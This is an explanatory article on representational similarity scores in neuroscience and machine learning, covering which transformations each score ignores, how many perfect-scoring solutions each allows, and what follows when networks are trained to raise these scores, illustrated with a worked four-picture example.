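# Which transformations representational similarity scores ignore, and what follows when networks are trained on them

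## What a similarity score compares and how it becomes a training target

A representational similarity score measures how alike the internal activity of two systems is when both receive the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. An artificial neural network passes each input through layers of simple computing units, and each unit outputs a single number, its activation. Brain recordings take the same form, with one number per neuron, or per small block of scanned tissue, for each picture the animal or person looks at.

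Outputs alone would be easier to compare, but two networks can agree in their outputs while they differ inside. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, compare this to the sorting procedures quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same list by quite different steps. This is a serious problem for neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want a model to match both behaviour and internal activity closely enough that it differs from a brain no more than one brain differs from another.

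### Rows that correspond and columns that do not

A similarity score compares two *representation matrices*, one for each system. Each matrix has one row per stimulus and one column per unit, so the entry in row 5, column 12 is the activation of unit 12 in response to stimulus 5. Each column's mean is subtracted before the comparison, so a unit's constant background level has no effect. Both systems receive the same stimuli, called the *probe set*. The score depends only on responses to these stimuli, so two networks that agree on 270 photographs may disagree on the next one. The matrix to be matched is the *target*, X, and the matrix of the network under study is the *model*, Y.

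Each row of X stands for the same picture as the matching row of Y, but the columns have no such correspondence. A network starts training from random weights, and nothing in the procedure ties a particular feature to unit 12 rather than unit 40. Swapping the two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Two monkeys' neurons have no common numbering either, and the tables often differ in width, with a few hundred neurons on one side and thousands of units on the other. Subtracting one table from the other is therefore meaningless, or impossible when the widths differ, so anyone who designs a score must first decide which differences between the tables to ignore.

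Most similarity scores ignore the order of the units, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Researchers disagree about which other transformations a score should ignore. Each stimulus can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating all the points together changes the units' activations but not the distances between stimuli, so many researchers treat a rotated representation as the same representation. Klabunde and colleagues mention that this would be wrong for word representations whose axes carry a meaning, such as an axis running from "bright" to "dark". They also describe a dispute over whether scores should ignore more than rotation. Raghu and coauthors argued that a score should ignore any invertible linear transformation of the units, since the next layer of the network could undo it. Kornblith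 and coauthors replied that such transformations do affect training, and that once units outnumber stimuli, all full-rank representations would count as equivalent.

Similarity scores differ in what they compare and how. *Linear predictivity* fits a weighted sum of model units to each target unit and measures how well these sums reproduce the target's activity. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) tabulates the distances between each system's responses to different stimuli and correlates the two tables. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares tables of inner products, each calculated by multiplying the activations for two stimuli unit by unit and adding the results. *Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one cloud of points to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. *Soft matching* pairs individual units of the two systems, and can split a unit's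 weight among several partners when the systems have different numbers of units.

In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams sorts similarity scores by what a high value means. A high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, though the reverse may not be true. A high RSA or CKA score means that the two systems organise the information in the same way. Williams considers both kinds of score legitimate but warns against conflating them. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds differ sharply. One system encodes a signal A in 99% of its neurons and a signal B in 1%, and another system does the reverse. Both represent exactly the same information, and they would score as identical under regression but very dissimilar under RSA.

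### The score as a training target

Measuring leaves both systems as they are. A researcher who trains on a score changes one of them. Training a network means lowering a number, the loss, by many small adjustments to the network's weights, and the score enters as a second term in that number:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - s(X, Y)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the ordinary task, such as naming the object in a photograph, $s(X,Y)$ is the similarity score, whose best value is 1, and λ sets how much similarity counts relative to the task. When λ is zero, the network trains as usual. If the measure is a distance, such as Procrustes distance, it replaces $1 - s$. At each step, the network processes a batch of task inputs, which gives the first term, and a batch of probe stimuli, which gives Y. The program then compares Y with the stored X and adjusts the network's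 weights to reduce the sum of the two terms.

To serve as a training target, the score must be differentiable, so that a small change in the activations produces a small and computable change in the score. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that rank correlation, a popular way of comparing distance tables in RSA, is not differentiable, and that ordinary (Pearson) correlation can replace it. They also warn that in spaces with many dimensions some nonlinear transformation can probably map almost any representation onto almost any other, so a good fit on the training stimuli proves little until the researcher tests it on held-out measurements.

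Lu and Wang (2025), in *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, distinguish two ways of training networks on brain data. Similarity-based methods optimise a score, as above, while encoding-based methods give the network the extra task of generating the recorded brain activity. Their own network uses an encoding-based method. When the module added to generate the activity is linear, this approach comes close to training on linear predictivity.

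Targets come from brain recordings, human similarity judgements or other networks. For similarity judgements, people say which pictures seem alike, and their answers form a table of similarities. The table has no units in it, so it suits RSA or CKA directly, whereas linear predictivity and soft matching require the judgements to be turned into coordinates first. When the target is another network, it is most often a large "teacher" whose representations a small "student" learns to imitate. *Representational alignment* is the usual name for the agreement that this work measures or tries to increase. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) describes a variant in which two artificial agents play a communication game, with RSA used both to measure their agreement and as an added loss that keeps their messages related to the images.

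Researchers who train networks on similarity scores mostly hope for better or more robust performance. In *Training neural networks to mimic the brain improves object recognition performance*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 392 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys viewing 270 natural images. They trained a network to classify a different set of photographs and, during the first 10 of 100 passes through those photographs, penalised the squared difference between the network's table of stimulus similarities and the monkeys'. Accuracy was best when the similarity term was a tenth the size of the classification term, and larger weights reduced it. They then scrambled the recordings so that each neuron kept its range of firing rates but lost its connection to particular images. Networks trained with this scrambled target did nearly as well. Most of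 the gain, then, cannot have come from what V1 represents about images, and Federer and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the activity account for much of it.

Results on robustness look more specific to the brain. In the same year, Li, Brendel and colleagues, in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, took their target from recordings of mouse visual cortex, using a predictive model to filter out much of the noise. On images with the heaviest added noise, their network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the same architecture without the similarity term. A scrambled target also helped, but less. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from a late stage of visual processing in six macaques. Networks that resembled this stage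 more closely also behaved more like humans and were more robust to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to cause errors). Neither benefit extended to object categories missing from the training recordings.

The approach has since been used outside vision. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained networks to steer a simulated arm while aligning their internal states with motor cortex activity from three macaques. They subtract α times a score from the task loss, which is equivalent to the formula above because $-\alpha s$ and $\alpha(1-s)$ differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. Their score comes from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each system's units that correlate best. On the trained reaches, the median error was 12.9–72.5% lower than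 with training on the task alone. A target made from the recorded hand movements, with no neural data, gave the lowest error in 8 of 18 comparisons, and the cortical target did so in the other 10.

Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that checking a system's outputs cannot settle whether it will stay aligned with human values or only appears aligned under test. They suggest that a human-like internal structure might help, at least as preparation for more targeted methods, but report no experiment on this. Even for ordinary learning, more similarity is not always better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a U-shaped relation between a network's similarity to humans and its ability to learn from a few examples, with networks in the middle of the range doing worst. Moderately increasing a network's similarity to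 humans could therefore make it worse at this kind of learning.

All of these projects run into Goodhart's law, the observation credited to the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a network scores high without being trained to, the score is evidence that it shares structure with the target. If it was trained to raise the score, a high value is expected, and its worth as evidence depends on how many ways the network had of raising it without sharing that structure. Such a rise is called *gaming* here, with no intent implied. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimised synthetic data directly to raise their similarity to five sets of neural recordings. It found that values near the maximum, particularly for CKA and plain linear regression, did not guarantee that the data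 encoded the task's variables as the brain did. Synthetic data have no task to perform, so the result shows that the scores can be gamed, but not how often this would happen when a network is trained.

A demanding score carries the opposite risk, *over-constraint*, which means ruling out good solutions. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) proposes using brain-derived distance tables to help train audio models, but also asks whether some high-performing models do not resemble brain activity. If such models exist, a target that penalises them would over-constrain training.

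### An example with four stimuli

A case small enough to work by hand makes these risks easier to tell apart. Take four pictures that cross two factors. Factor A is what the picture shows, an animal or a tool. Factor B is the medium, a photograph or a drawing. In the order animal photograph, animal drawing, tool photograph, tool drawing, three patterns of activity are possible building blocks:

- $u = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, which follows A;
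- $v = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, which follows B;
- $w = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, which is uncorrelated with both.

Each of the three patterns sums to zero, and any centred activity over the four pictures is a weighted sum of them. The target has two units, $3u$ and $v$. If we measure variance as the sum of squared activations over the four pictures, the first unit has a variance of 4 × 9 = 36 and the second has 4, so A accounts for 36 of the total variance of 40 and B for 4. Three models also have two units each and a total variance of 40.

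| Representation | First unit | Second unit | Variance along $u$ (A) | Variance along $v$ (B) | Variance along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $3u$ | $v$ | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotated model | $(3u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(3u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Reweighted model | $u$ | $3v$ | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Model that lost B | $3u$ | $w$ | 36 | 0 | 4 |

The rotated model is the target turned by 45 degrees. It keeps both factors in their original proportions and every distance between pictures. But each of its units now responds to both factors instead of one, with a variance of 18 from A and 2 from B, so neither unit has a counterpart in the target.

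The reweighted model keeps that division, with one unit for A and one for B, so a reader could recover either factor exactly from its activity. Only the relative weights of the factors have changed, much as in the 99% and 1% case above, but this changes the distances between pictures. In the target, an animal photograph is closer to an animal drawing (distance 2) than to a tool photograph (distance 6). In the reweighted model, these two distances are swapped.

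The model that lost B perfectly reproduces the target's first unit, which accounts for nine tenths of the target's variance. Its second unit has the right amount of activity but encodes the wrong information. No weighted sum of the two units separates photographs from drawings. A network whose task required only A could therefore end up with this representation without performing any worse, but one that also had to identify the medium would fail if it relied on a linear readout. Multiplying the signs of the two units would recover B, but the last layer of an ordinary classifier only computes weighted sums.

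## Invariance and the set of networks that score perfectly

In the four-picture example, the set of models that match the target perfectly depends on the score. Procrustes distance is zero for the rotated model but not for the reweighted one. Linear predictivity is perfect for both, because weighted sums of either model's units recover $3u$ and $v$ exactly. The model that lost B is not a perfect match under either score.

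The *invariance class* of a score is the set of transformations of a representation that leave the score unchanged. The transformations that matter here are matrices T that multiply the model's representation Y on the right, so that each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. T belongs to the class if $s(X, YT) = s(X, Y)$ for every Y, where X is the target. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines invariance with transformations of both representations, but in training the target stays fixed, so only transformations of Y matter. A score can ignore different transformations of X and Y. Linear regression, for example, ignores any invertible linear transformation of the units that do the predicting, but not of the units that they predict (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*).

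The *solution set* of a score, for a given target X, contains every model representation that gets a perfect score. X matches itself perfectly, so XT does too for every T in the score's invariance class. For some scores, the set contains nothing else, at least when model and target have equally many units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove this for distances that measure the gap left after the best rotation or the best reordering of units. Such a distance is zero exactly when an allowed transformation turns one representation into the other. Other scores have larger solution sets. RSA with rank correlation, for example, gives a perfect score whenever the distances between stimuli come in the same order in model and target, whatever their sizes.

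A measure's invariances determine only which pairs of networks score perfectly. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, compared 11 language models using four measures with the same invariances, and the measures often gave conflicting results about which models were alike.

### Three nested classes and one that does not fit

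A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it only reorders the units. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects the cloud of stimuli and preserves all its distances and angles ("rotation" will cover reflections too). Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, as Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance*, so permutations are a special kind of rotation. Every rotation has an inverse, $Q^\top$, so rotations are a special kind of invertible linear map.

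If one score's solution set contains another's, the first score is more *permissive* and the second is *stricter*. By this definition, linear predictivity is more permissive than Procrustes distance, which is more permissive than a distance that matches units one to one.

Not all scores can be ordered from strict to permissive as these three can. The reweighted model is the target with its first unit divided by 3 and its second multiplied by 3. This map is linear and invertible, but it isn't a rotation, because it changes distances. Khosla and Williams describe a version of soft matching that uses correlations and therefore scales every unit to the same length first. That score is perfect for the reweighted model but not for the rotated one, while Procrustes distance does the reverse, so neither is more permissive than the other.

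Any invertible matrix factors into a rotation, a rescaling of each axis and a second rotation (the singular value decomposition). Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a score which ignores both rotation and separate rescaling of the axes ignores every invertible linear map. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses the same factorisation for scores that compare only the order of similarities. These scores ignore rotation, but in general they ignore the rescaling only if it is uniform. The swapped distances in the reweighted model show how unequal rescaling can change the order.

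Whether a similarity score should ignore rotation depends on the layer. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues argue that it should for the last layer of a language model. The individual units there have no special meaning, they reason, since applying any rotation to all the weight matrices that write into that layer would rotate the representation in the same way. The argument is weaker for a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit, because that function gives the units' own axes a special role.

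### Counting what each score leaves free

Solution sets differ greatly in size. Let the target have d units and the model p units, and let m be the number of stimuli minus one. Centring makes each column sum to zero, so a column contains m independent numbers and the whole model representation contains mp. Assume that the target has full rank, meaning that none of its units is a weighted sum of the others, which requires d to be no larger than m.

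Take p = d first.

- **One-to-one unit matching** accepts the target with its columns in any order. There are d! orders, and no two give the same matrix, so the solution set consists of d! isolated points. (The correlation version also leaves one positive scale factor free for each unit.)
- **Procrustes distance** accepts XQ for every orthogonal Q. Such a matrix has d² entries. The condition $Q^\top Q = I$ is a symmetric table of equations, of which d(d+1)/2 are distinct, and this leaves d(d−1)/2 dimensions. Two units leave one dimension, the angle of rotation.
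- **CKA** is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, treated as long vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the tables are proportional, and then Y is a rotated copy of X times a constant. Overall scale adds one dimension, for a total of d(d−1)/2 + 1. The angular form of Procrustes distance also ignores overall scale and has the same count.
- **Linear predictivity** accepts XA for every invertible A. Nearly all matrices are invertible, so all d² entries are free.

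The last count exceeds the Procrustes count by d(d+1)/2, the number of distinct variances and covariances among d units. Linear predictivity ignores exactly these variances and covariances in the model, in addition to rotation. Conversely, Kornblith and colleagues show that any rotation-invariant score becomes invariant to all invertible linear maps if one first makes the units uncorrelated and equal in variance.

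Perfect linear predictivity quickly becomes a weaker constraint as the model grows wider than the target. A target unit is a point in a space of m dimensions, and the model's p units span a p-dimensional subspace if none is redundant. The model predicts the target unit perfectly if the unit lies in that subspace, so its component along each of the m − p remaining directions must be zero. This gives m − p equations for one target unit and d(m − p) for all d units. Once p reaches m, there are no equations left, and the model can predict any target perfectly.

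For Procrustes distance, Williams and colleagues suggest padding the narrower representation with silent units. A perfect model is then the target rotated into a larger space, Y = XW, where W has d rows and p columns and its rows are perpendicular and of unit length. This leaves dp − d(d+1)/2 dimensions. With 100 target units and 1,001 stimuli, so that m = 1,000, the counts are:

| | p = 100 | p = 900 | p = 1,000 |
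|---|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers in the model's representation | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Equations for perfect linear prediction | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Dimensions left free by linear predictivity | 10,000 | 890,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dimensions left free by Procrustes distance | 4,950 | 84,950 | 94,950 |
| Dimensions left free by CKA | 4,951 | 84,951 | 94,951 |

At p = 100, a perfect score on linear predictivity leaves the model twice as many degrees of freedom as a perfect score on Procrustes distance, but both fix at least nine tenths of the model's activity. At p = 900, Procrustes distance still fixes at least nine tenths, while linear predictivity fixes about one hundredth, because the model's units span 900 of the 1,000 dimensions and the target takes up only 100 of these. The other 800 are unconstrained. One-to-one matching at p = 100 allows 100! perfect solutions,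 a number with 158 digits, but no continuous variation.

These are counts of matrices, and a particular architecture may be unable to produce some of them. They also hold for one probe set. Each additional stimulus adds d equations to perfect linear prediction, so a larger probe set helps as long as m exceeds p. The choice of stimuli also matters, and no invariance class captures its effect. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used RSA to compare speech models with the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Trained models matched this layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average. Going from five categories to 28 moved it by only 0.005.

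### When units are as many as stimuli

The zero in the table is a case of a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. Let X and Y be two representations of n stimuli by p units each, both of rank n, which requires $p \ge n$. Let s be any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for every Z, so both networks get the same score against any representation, whatever they compute. Centring the columns removes one dimension, so m replaces n in the conditions on rank and p.

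The proof constructs an invertible linear map from X to Y. X has n rows and p columns. Adding p − n rows that are perpendicular to the existing ones and independent of each other gives a square invertible matrix X′, and the same construction extends Y to Y′. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so a score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations is the same for X and Y as for X and itself.

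Four pictures give m = 3, so three units are enough to show this. A model with units $u+v$, $v+w$ and $u+w$ has none that resembles either of the target's units, $3u$ and $v$. But the first plus the third minus the second equals $2u$, and the first plus the second minus the third equals $2v$, so both target units are exact weighted sums of the model's units. Three units with random activations would also work, unless one happened to be redundant.

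When the theorem applies, the score is the same for all full-rank representations, so its gradient is zero and adding it to the loss does nothing. This can happen unintentionally, because the score is computed on a batch that may contain fewer probe stimuli than the layer has units. For a layer of 2,048 units and a batch of 256 stimuli, plain linear predictivity fitted and scored on the same batch equals 1 from the first step. If the score is computed on held-out stimuli or large regression weights are penalised, it is no longer strictly invariant in this regime, so its gradient need not be zero.

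Kornblith and colleagues found it "somewhat unnatural" that a score might need more examples than the network had trained on, as it would for some convolutional networks. To test the drawbacks of the invariance, they also trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights and checked how often each score identified the corresponding layer in another copy as the most similar. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two summaries of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores linear maps on both sides, 1.4% and 10.6%. On Transformers, scored on 75,804 words and word fragments, canonical correlation did about as well as CKA. The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar, which is plausible for identical architectures.

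### What a score cannot push on

Training follows the gradient, and an invariant score has a gradient with gaps in it. Suppose T(t) is a smooth path of transformations inside the invariance class that starts from the identity at t = 0, and let G be its initial direction. The score of YT(t) is constant along the path, so its derivative at t = 0 is zero:

$$\langle \nabla_Y s,\; YG \rangle = 0$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. The equation means that the gradient is perpendicular to every change of activity that the class allows. For invertible linear maps, G can be any matrix, which gives p² flat directions if no model unit is redundant. For rotations, differentiating $Q^\top Q = I$ gives $G^\top = -G$, and there are p(p−1)/2 such directions. For overall scale, G is the identity. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive the same property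 for a network's weights in *Neural Mechanics*. If a smooth transformation of the weights leaves a function unchanged, the function's gradient is perpendicular to the direction in which the transformation moves the weights.

The effect is easiest to see when Y is a free table of numbers, with no network behind it, that follows the gradient of linear predictivity in infinitely small steps. The equation holds for every G, so $Y^\top \dot Y = 0$, where $\dot Y$ is the rate of change of Y. The table of variances and covariances of the model's units, $Y^\top Y$, therefore never changes. If the four-picture example starts with two uncorrelated units of variance 20 each and reaches a perfect score, the model will have a variance of 20 along $u$ and 20 along $v$, while the target has 36 and 4. The starting point alone determines how the two factors are weighted. Under CKA only the total variance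 of 40 stays constant, and a perfect score divides it 36 to 4.

Rotational freedom produces no conserved quantity of this kind. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) gives the general rule that, locally, conserved quantities correspond one to one to the fields of flat directions that are "closed", which roughly means that each field is the gradient of some quantity. The field for uniform rescaling is closed, since it is the gradient of half the total squared activity, but the fields for rotation are not.

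Kunin and colleagues show that the finite steps of actual training break these conservation laws, as do momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The optimiser also matters. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* adjusted synthetic data with Adam, which rescales the step for each number separately, so its steps need not be perpendicular to the flat directions even though the gradient is.

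Training a network on the score changes its activity through the weights. A weight change that only moves the probe activity along a flat direction leaves the score unchanged, although a step that raises the score may move the activity along flat directions as a side effect. Along these directions, the total loss changes only through the task loss and any regularisation the researcher has added.

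The task loss is often the same across these networks too. If a linear readout with weights V follows the layer, replacing Y by YA and V by $A^{-1}V$ leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay can still favour some of these networks over others. To output $u$, a readout from the target needs a single weight of 1/3 on the unit $3u$, and the square of that weight is 1/9. The rotated model needs two smaller weights whose squares also add up to 1/9. The reweighted model needs a weight of 1, whose square is nine times as large. So weight decay on the readout favours a representation in which the factor that the task needs is large, but rotating the representation does not change the penalty.

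If nothing else in training favours one perfect-scoring network over another, the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Consider a unit with the common ReLU function, which passes positive inputs on and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the network's output nor its linear predictivity score. Kunin and colleagues show that, in the limit of small training steps, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights therefore keeps its initial value. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) obtains the same law for whole layers. Weight decay shrinks the difference towards zero. CKA and Procrustes distance depend on the scale of each unit, so when a network is trained on either of them, the target helps to determine that scale.

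Rotation is different because training is less likely to favor one rotation over another. Kornblith and colleagues argue that if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activity gives the same range of outcomes as training on the original. Yet Khosla and Williams find that the responses of individual units in deep layers agree across networks more than chance would predict, so the axes that training produces aren't entirely random. Counting the dimensions that a score leaves unconstrained can't show how much trained networks vary along them, so that has to be measured.

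Symmetries among the stimuli can also give different models the same score. In the four-picture example, swapping the animals with the tools leaves the target's inner products unchanged. A one-unit model that responds only to the animal photograph therefore gets the same CKA as one that responds only to the tool photograph, although neither is a rotation of the other. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) proves that, for a loss that compares inner products with a fixed table of similarities, any symmetry of the table is also a symmetry of the loss. These symmetries matter when a network cannot match the table, because training may then produce any of several equally imperfect representations. They don't add perfect solutions, since any two models that match the table exactly are already rotations of each other.

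A score that ignores only permutations has no flat directions of its own, because no smooth path leads from one ordering of the units to another through orderings alone. The gradient can therefore push on every entry of Y. Reordered copies of the target are separate optima. In the four-picture example, (3u, v) and (v, 3u) are both perfect. Halfway between them, both units equal $(3u+v)/2$ and the squared matching distance is 20, half that of a completely silent model. If the entries of Y are optimized directly in small gradient steps, Y moves straight to the nearest reordered copy of the target and the pairing of units never changes. A network's weights affect many units at once, so its pairing can change during training, and training may also stall where no small change of weights improves the match under the current pairing.

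## Linear predictivity, which ignores any linear remixing of units

Linear predictivity finds its weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error of the predictions. The weights form a matrix B with one row per model unit and one column per target unit:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert^2 = (Y^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top X$$

The double bars with the square denote the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the second expression requires that no model unit is redundant. The predicted responses are $YB^*$. The share of the target's variance that they capture is

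$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X - YB^*\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

This is 1 when the predictions are exact and 0 when they do no better than each unit's average.

A perfect score requires only that every target unit lie in the subspace that the model's units span. When a target unit lies outside it, the least-squares prediction is the unit's orthogonal projection onto the subspace. An invertible linear remixing of the model's units doesn't change the subspace, so it doesn't change the score.

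Adding units can't lower R² on the stimuli used for fitting, because each new unit either enlarges the subspace the units span or leaves it unchanged.

### The four pictures again

The rotated and reweighted models both score 1. The model that lost B, with the units $3u$ and $w$, predicts the target's first unit exactly. But $v$ is perpendicular to both of its units, so the best weights for $v$ are zero and none of its variance of 4 is explained. The same regression scores R² = 1 − 4/40 = 0.90 if we pool the errors over units, but (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 if we calculate R² for each target unit and average. Neuroscientists often report the median over neurons, which can stay high even when almost half of the neurons are unpredicted.

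Adding a third unit that responds only to the animal photograph raises this model's score to 1. After centring, the unit's activity is proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1), which equals $u + v + w$, so subtracting $w$ and a third of $3u$ leaves $v$. Yet we would not say that a detector for one picture represents the difference between photographs and drawings. Any third unit outside the span of the first two would have the same effect, because three independent units always give a score of 1 on four pictures.

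### What a ridge penalty changes

Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights:

$$B_\lambda = \arg\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert B\rVert^2 = (Y^\top Y + \lambda I)^{-1}Y^\top X$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty on B and is separate from the λ in the training loss. Along a principal component of the model with variance σ², ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares prediction by σ²/(σ² + λ). Components with variance well above λ are almost unchanged, and those with variance well below λ shrink towards zero. The ridge objective also equals the expected squared error of a linear readout when each model unit carries independent noise with a total variance of λ over the stimuli.

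With λ = 4, the reweighted model scores lower because its copy of A is faint. Its unit $u$ has a variance of 4, so ridge halves the prediction of $3u$ and leaves a quarter of the variance of $3u$ unexplained. The table gives R² for every model, fitted and scored on the same four pictures.

| Model | Ordinary, pooled | Ordinary, averaged over units | Ridge (λ = 4), pooled | Ridge (λ = 4), averaged over units |
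|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Reweighted | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Lost B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Lost B, with the third unit | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

When errors are pooled, ridge regression distinguishes the reweighted model from the target, but it ranks that model, which has both factors, below the model that lost B. The penalty favours models with high variance along the directions where the target has high variance, so a model can score higher even though it lacks some of the target's information.

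A model can also weaken a fixed penalty by scaling up its activity. If the reweighted model multiplies all its activity by ten, its variances grow a hundredfold, the penalty becomes negligible, and its pooled score rises from 0.77 to above 0.999. Any model whose span contains the target can approach a perfect score this way. Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing λ to suit the data, so larger activity no longer raises the score. But when the responses have little noise and there are many stimuli, the best λ is small and ridge regression again comes close to ordinary regression.

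### What held-out stimuli change

Cross-validation tests the fitted weights on stimuli that played no part in the fit. A common procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the stimuli into five groups.
2. Fit the weights on four of them, choosing λ by a further split within those four.
3. Predict the target's responses to the fifth group and compare them with the actual responses, using R² or a correlation.
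4. Repeat until each group has served once as the test, then average over the groups and summarise over the target units.

The procedure has been stable for years, though details vary. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) fitted ridge regression on 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%, to predict recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of visual processing that Dapello and colleagues also used. The Brain-Score benchmark, which ranks networks by their fit to primate data, used partial least squares, a regression on a few summary combinations of model units, in this case 25. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes its score as the median correlation over neurons in ten-fold cross-validation. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026)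 compared 162 networks with IT recordings from two macaques that had viewed 22,248 images. It first compressed each network to 50 dimensions, which keeps the fit far from saturation. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model would score below 1. This noise set a median ceiling of 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other.

Testing on held-out stimuli reveals the picture detector. We fit each model on three of the four pictures with a constant term, choosing the smallest weights among the many that fit perfectly. The three-unit model then predicts $v$ with the wrong sign on the fourth picture, whichever picture is left out, while the reweighted model predicts $v$ exactly in every case.

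Cross-validation rules out coincidental fits, but it doesn't make the score strict. The reweighted model passes because its linear relation to the target holds for every stimulus. Any invertible linear remixing of a model that passes will also pass, as long as the fitting stimuli outnumber the units. Given enough stimuli, so will a network that contains the target along with a thousand unrelated signals. With few stimuli, the regression puts some weight on the unrelated units by chance, which lowers the held-out score. This effect shrinks as stimuli are added, and the score has no other penalty for the unrelated signals.

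The held-out stimuli usually resemble the fitting stimuli, which limits the test further. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that researchers typically take both from a single domain, such as photographs of objects, and so learn little about predictions in other domains. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), an automated search modeled a simulated zebrafish brain whose true circuit was known. It found models that had state-of-the-art accuracy on held-out data but failed on stimuli of a new kind. Those models were more elaborate than a linear map, so the result concerns held-out accuracy in general.

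Data can get a high regression score without the expected content, even when the score is both regularised and cross-validated. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* also optimised synthetic data for a ridge score cross-validated across experimental conditions. At some penalty strengths, data with scores near 1 encoded the task's variables less well than the neural recordings did. Procrustes similarity was stricter than unregularised regression, since a Procrustes similarity of 0.9 guaranteed a regression score above 0.9. The regularised, cross-validated score, however, could vary independently of Procrustes similarity.

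Another way to constrain the map is to limit how many model units it may use. Without that limit, two models can make identical predictions for every image even though one has a single unit that matches the neuron and the other needs a mixture of all its units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) used sparse regressions to tell such cases apart. For the second visual area, V2, the models differed mainly in how well their few most predictive units predicted responses, and adding more units improved each model by about the same amount. Rotating a model's units can change its score under a sparse map, because a rotation can spread the signal of one useful unit over many.

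### Predicting in the other direction

Because the score doesn't penalize extra units in the predicting system, it depends on which system does the predicting. The three-unit model that lost B predicts the target perfectly on the four pictures. In the reverse direction, the target's units $3u$ and $v$ explain all of the variance of the model's first unit, none of the variance of its second unit $w$, and two thirds of the variance of its third. The pooled R² is 0.85 and the average over units is 0.56. Reverse prediction penalizes the model for whatever it has that the target lacks.

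The asymmetry is large in practice. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used neurons in macaque IT cortex to predict the units of artificial networks, and found that many units are poorly predictable even in networks that predict the neurons fairly well. Predictions between monkeys were symmetric, which they take as evidence of a real mismatch between networks and brains. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar adds that the parts of the networks that align with the brain also predict human behaviour better.

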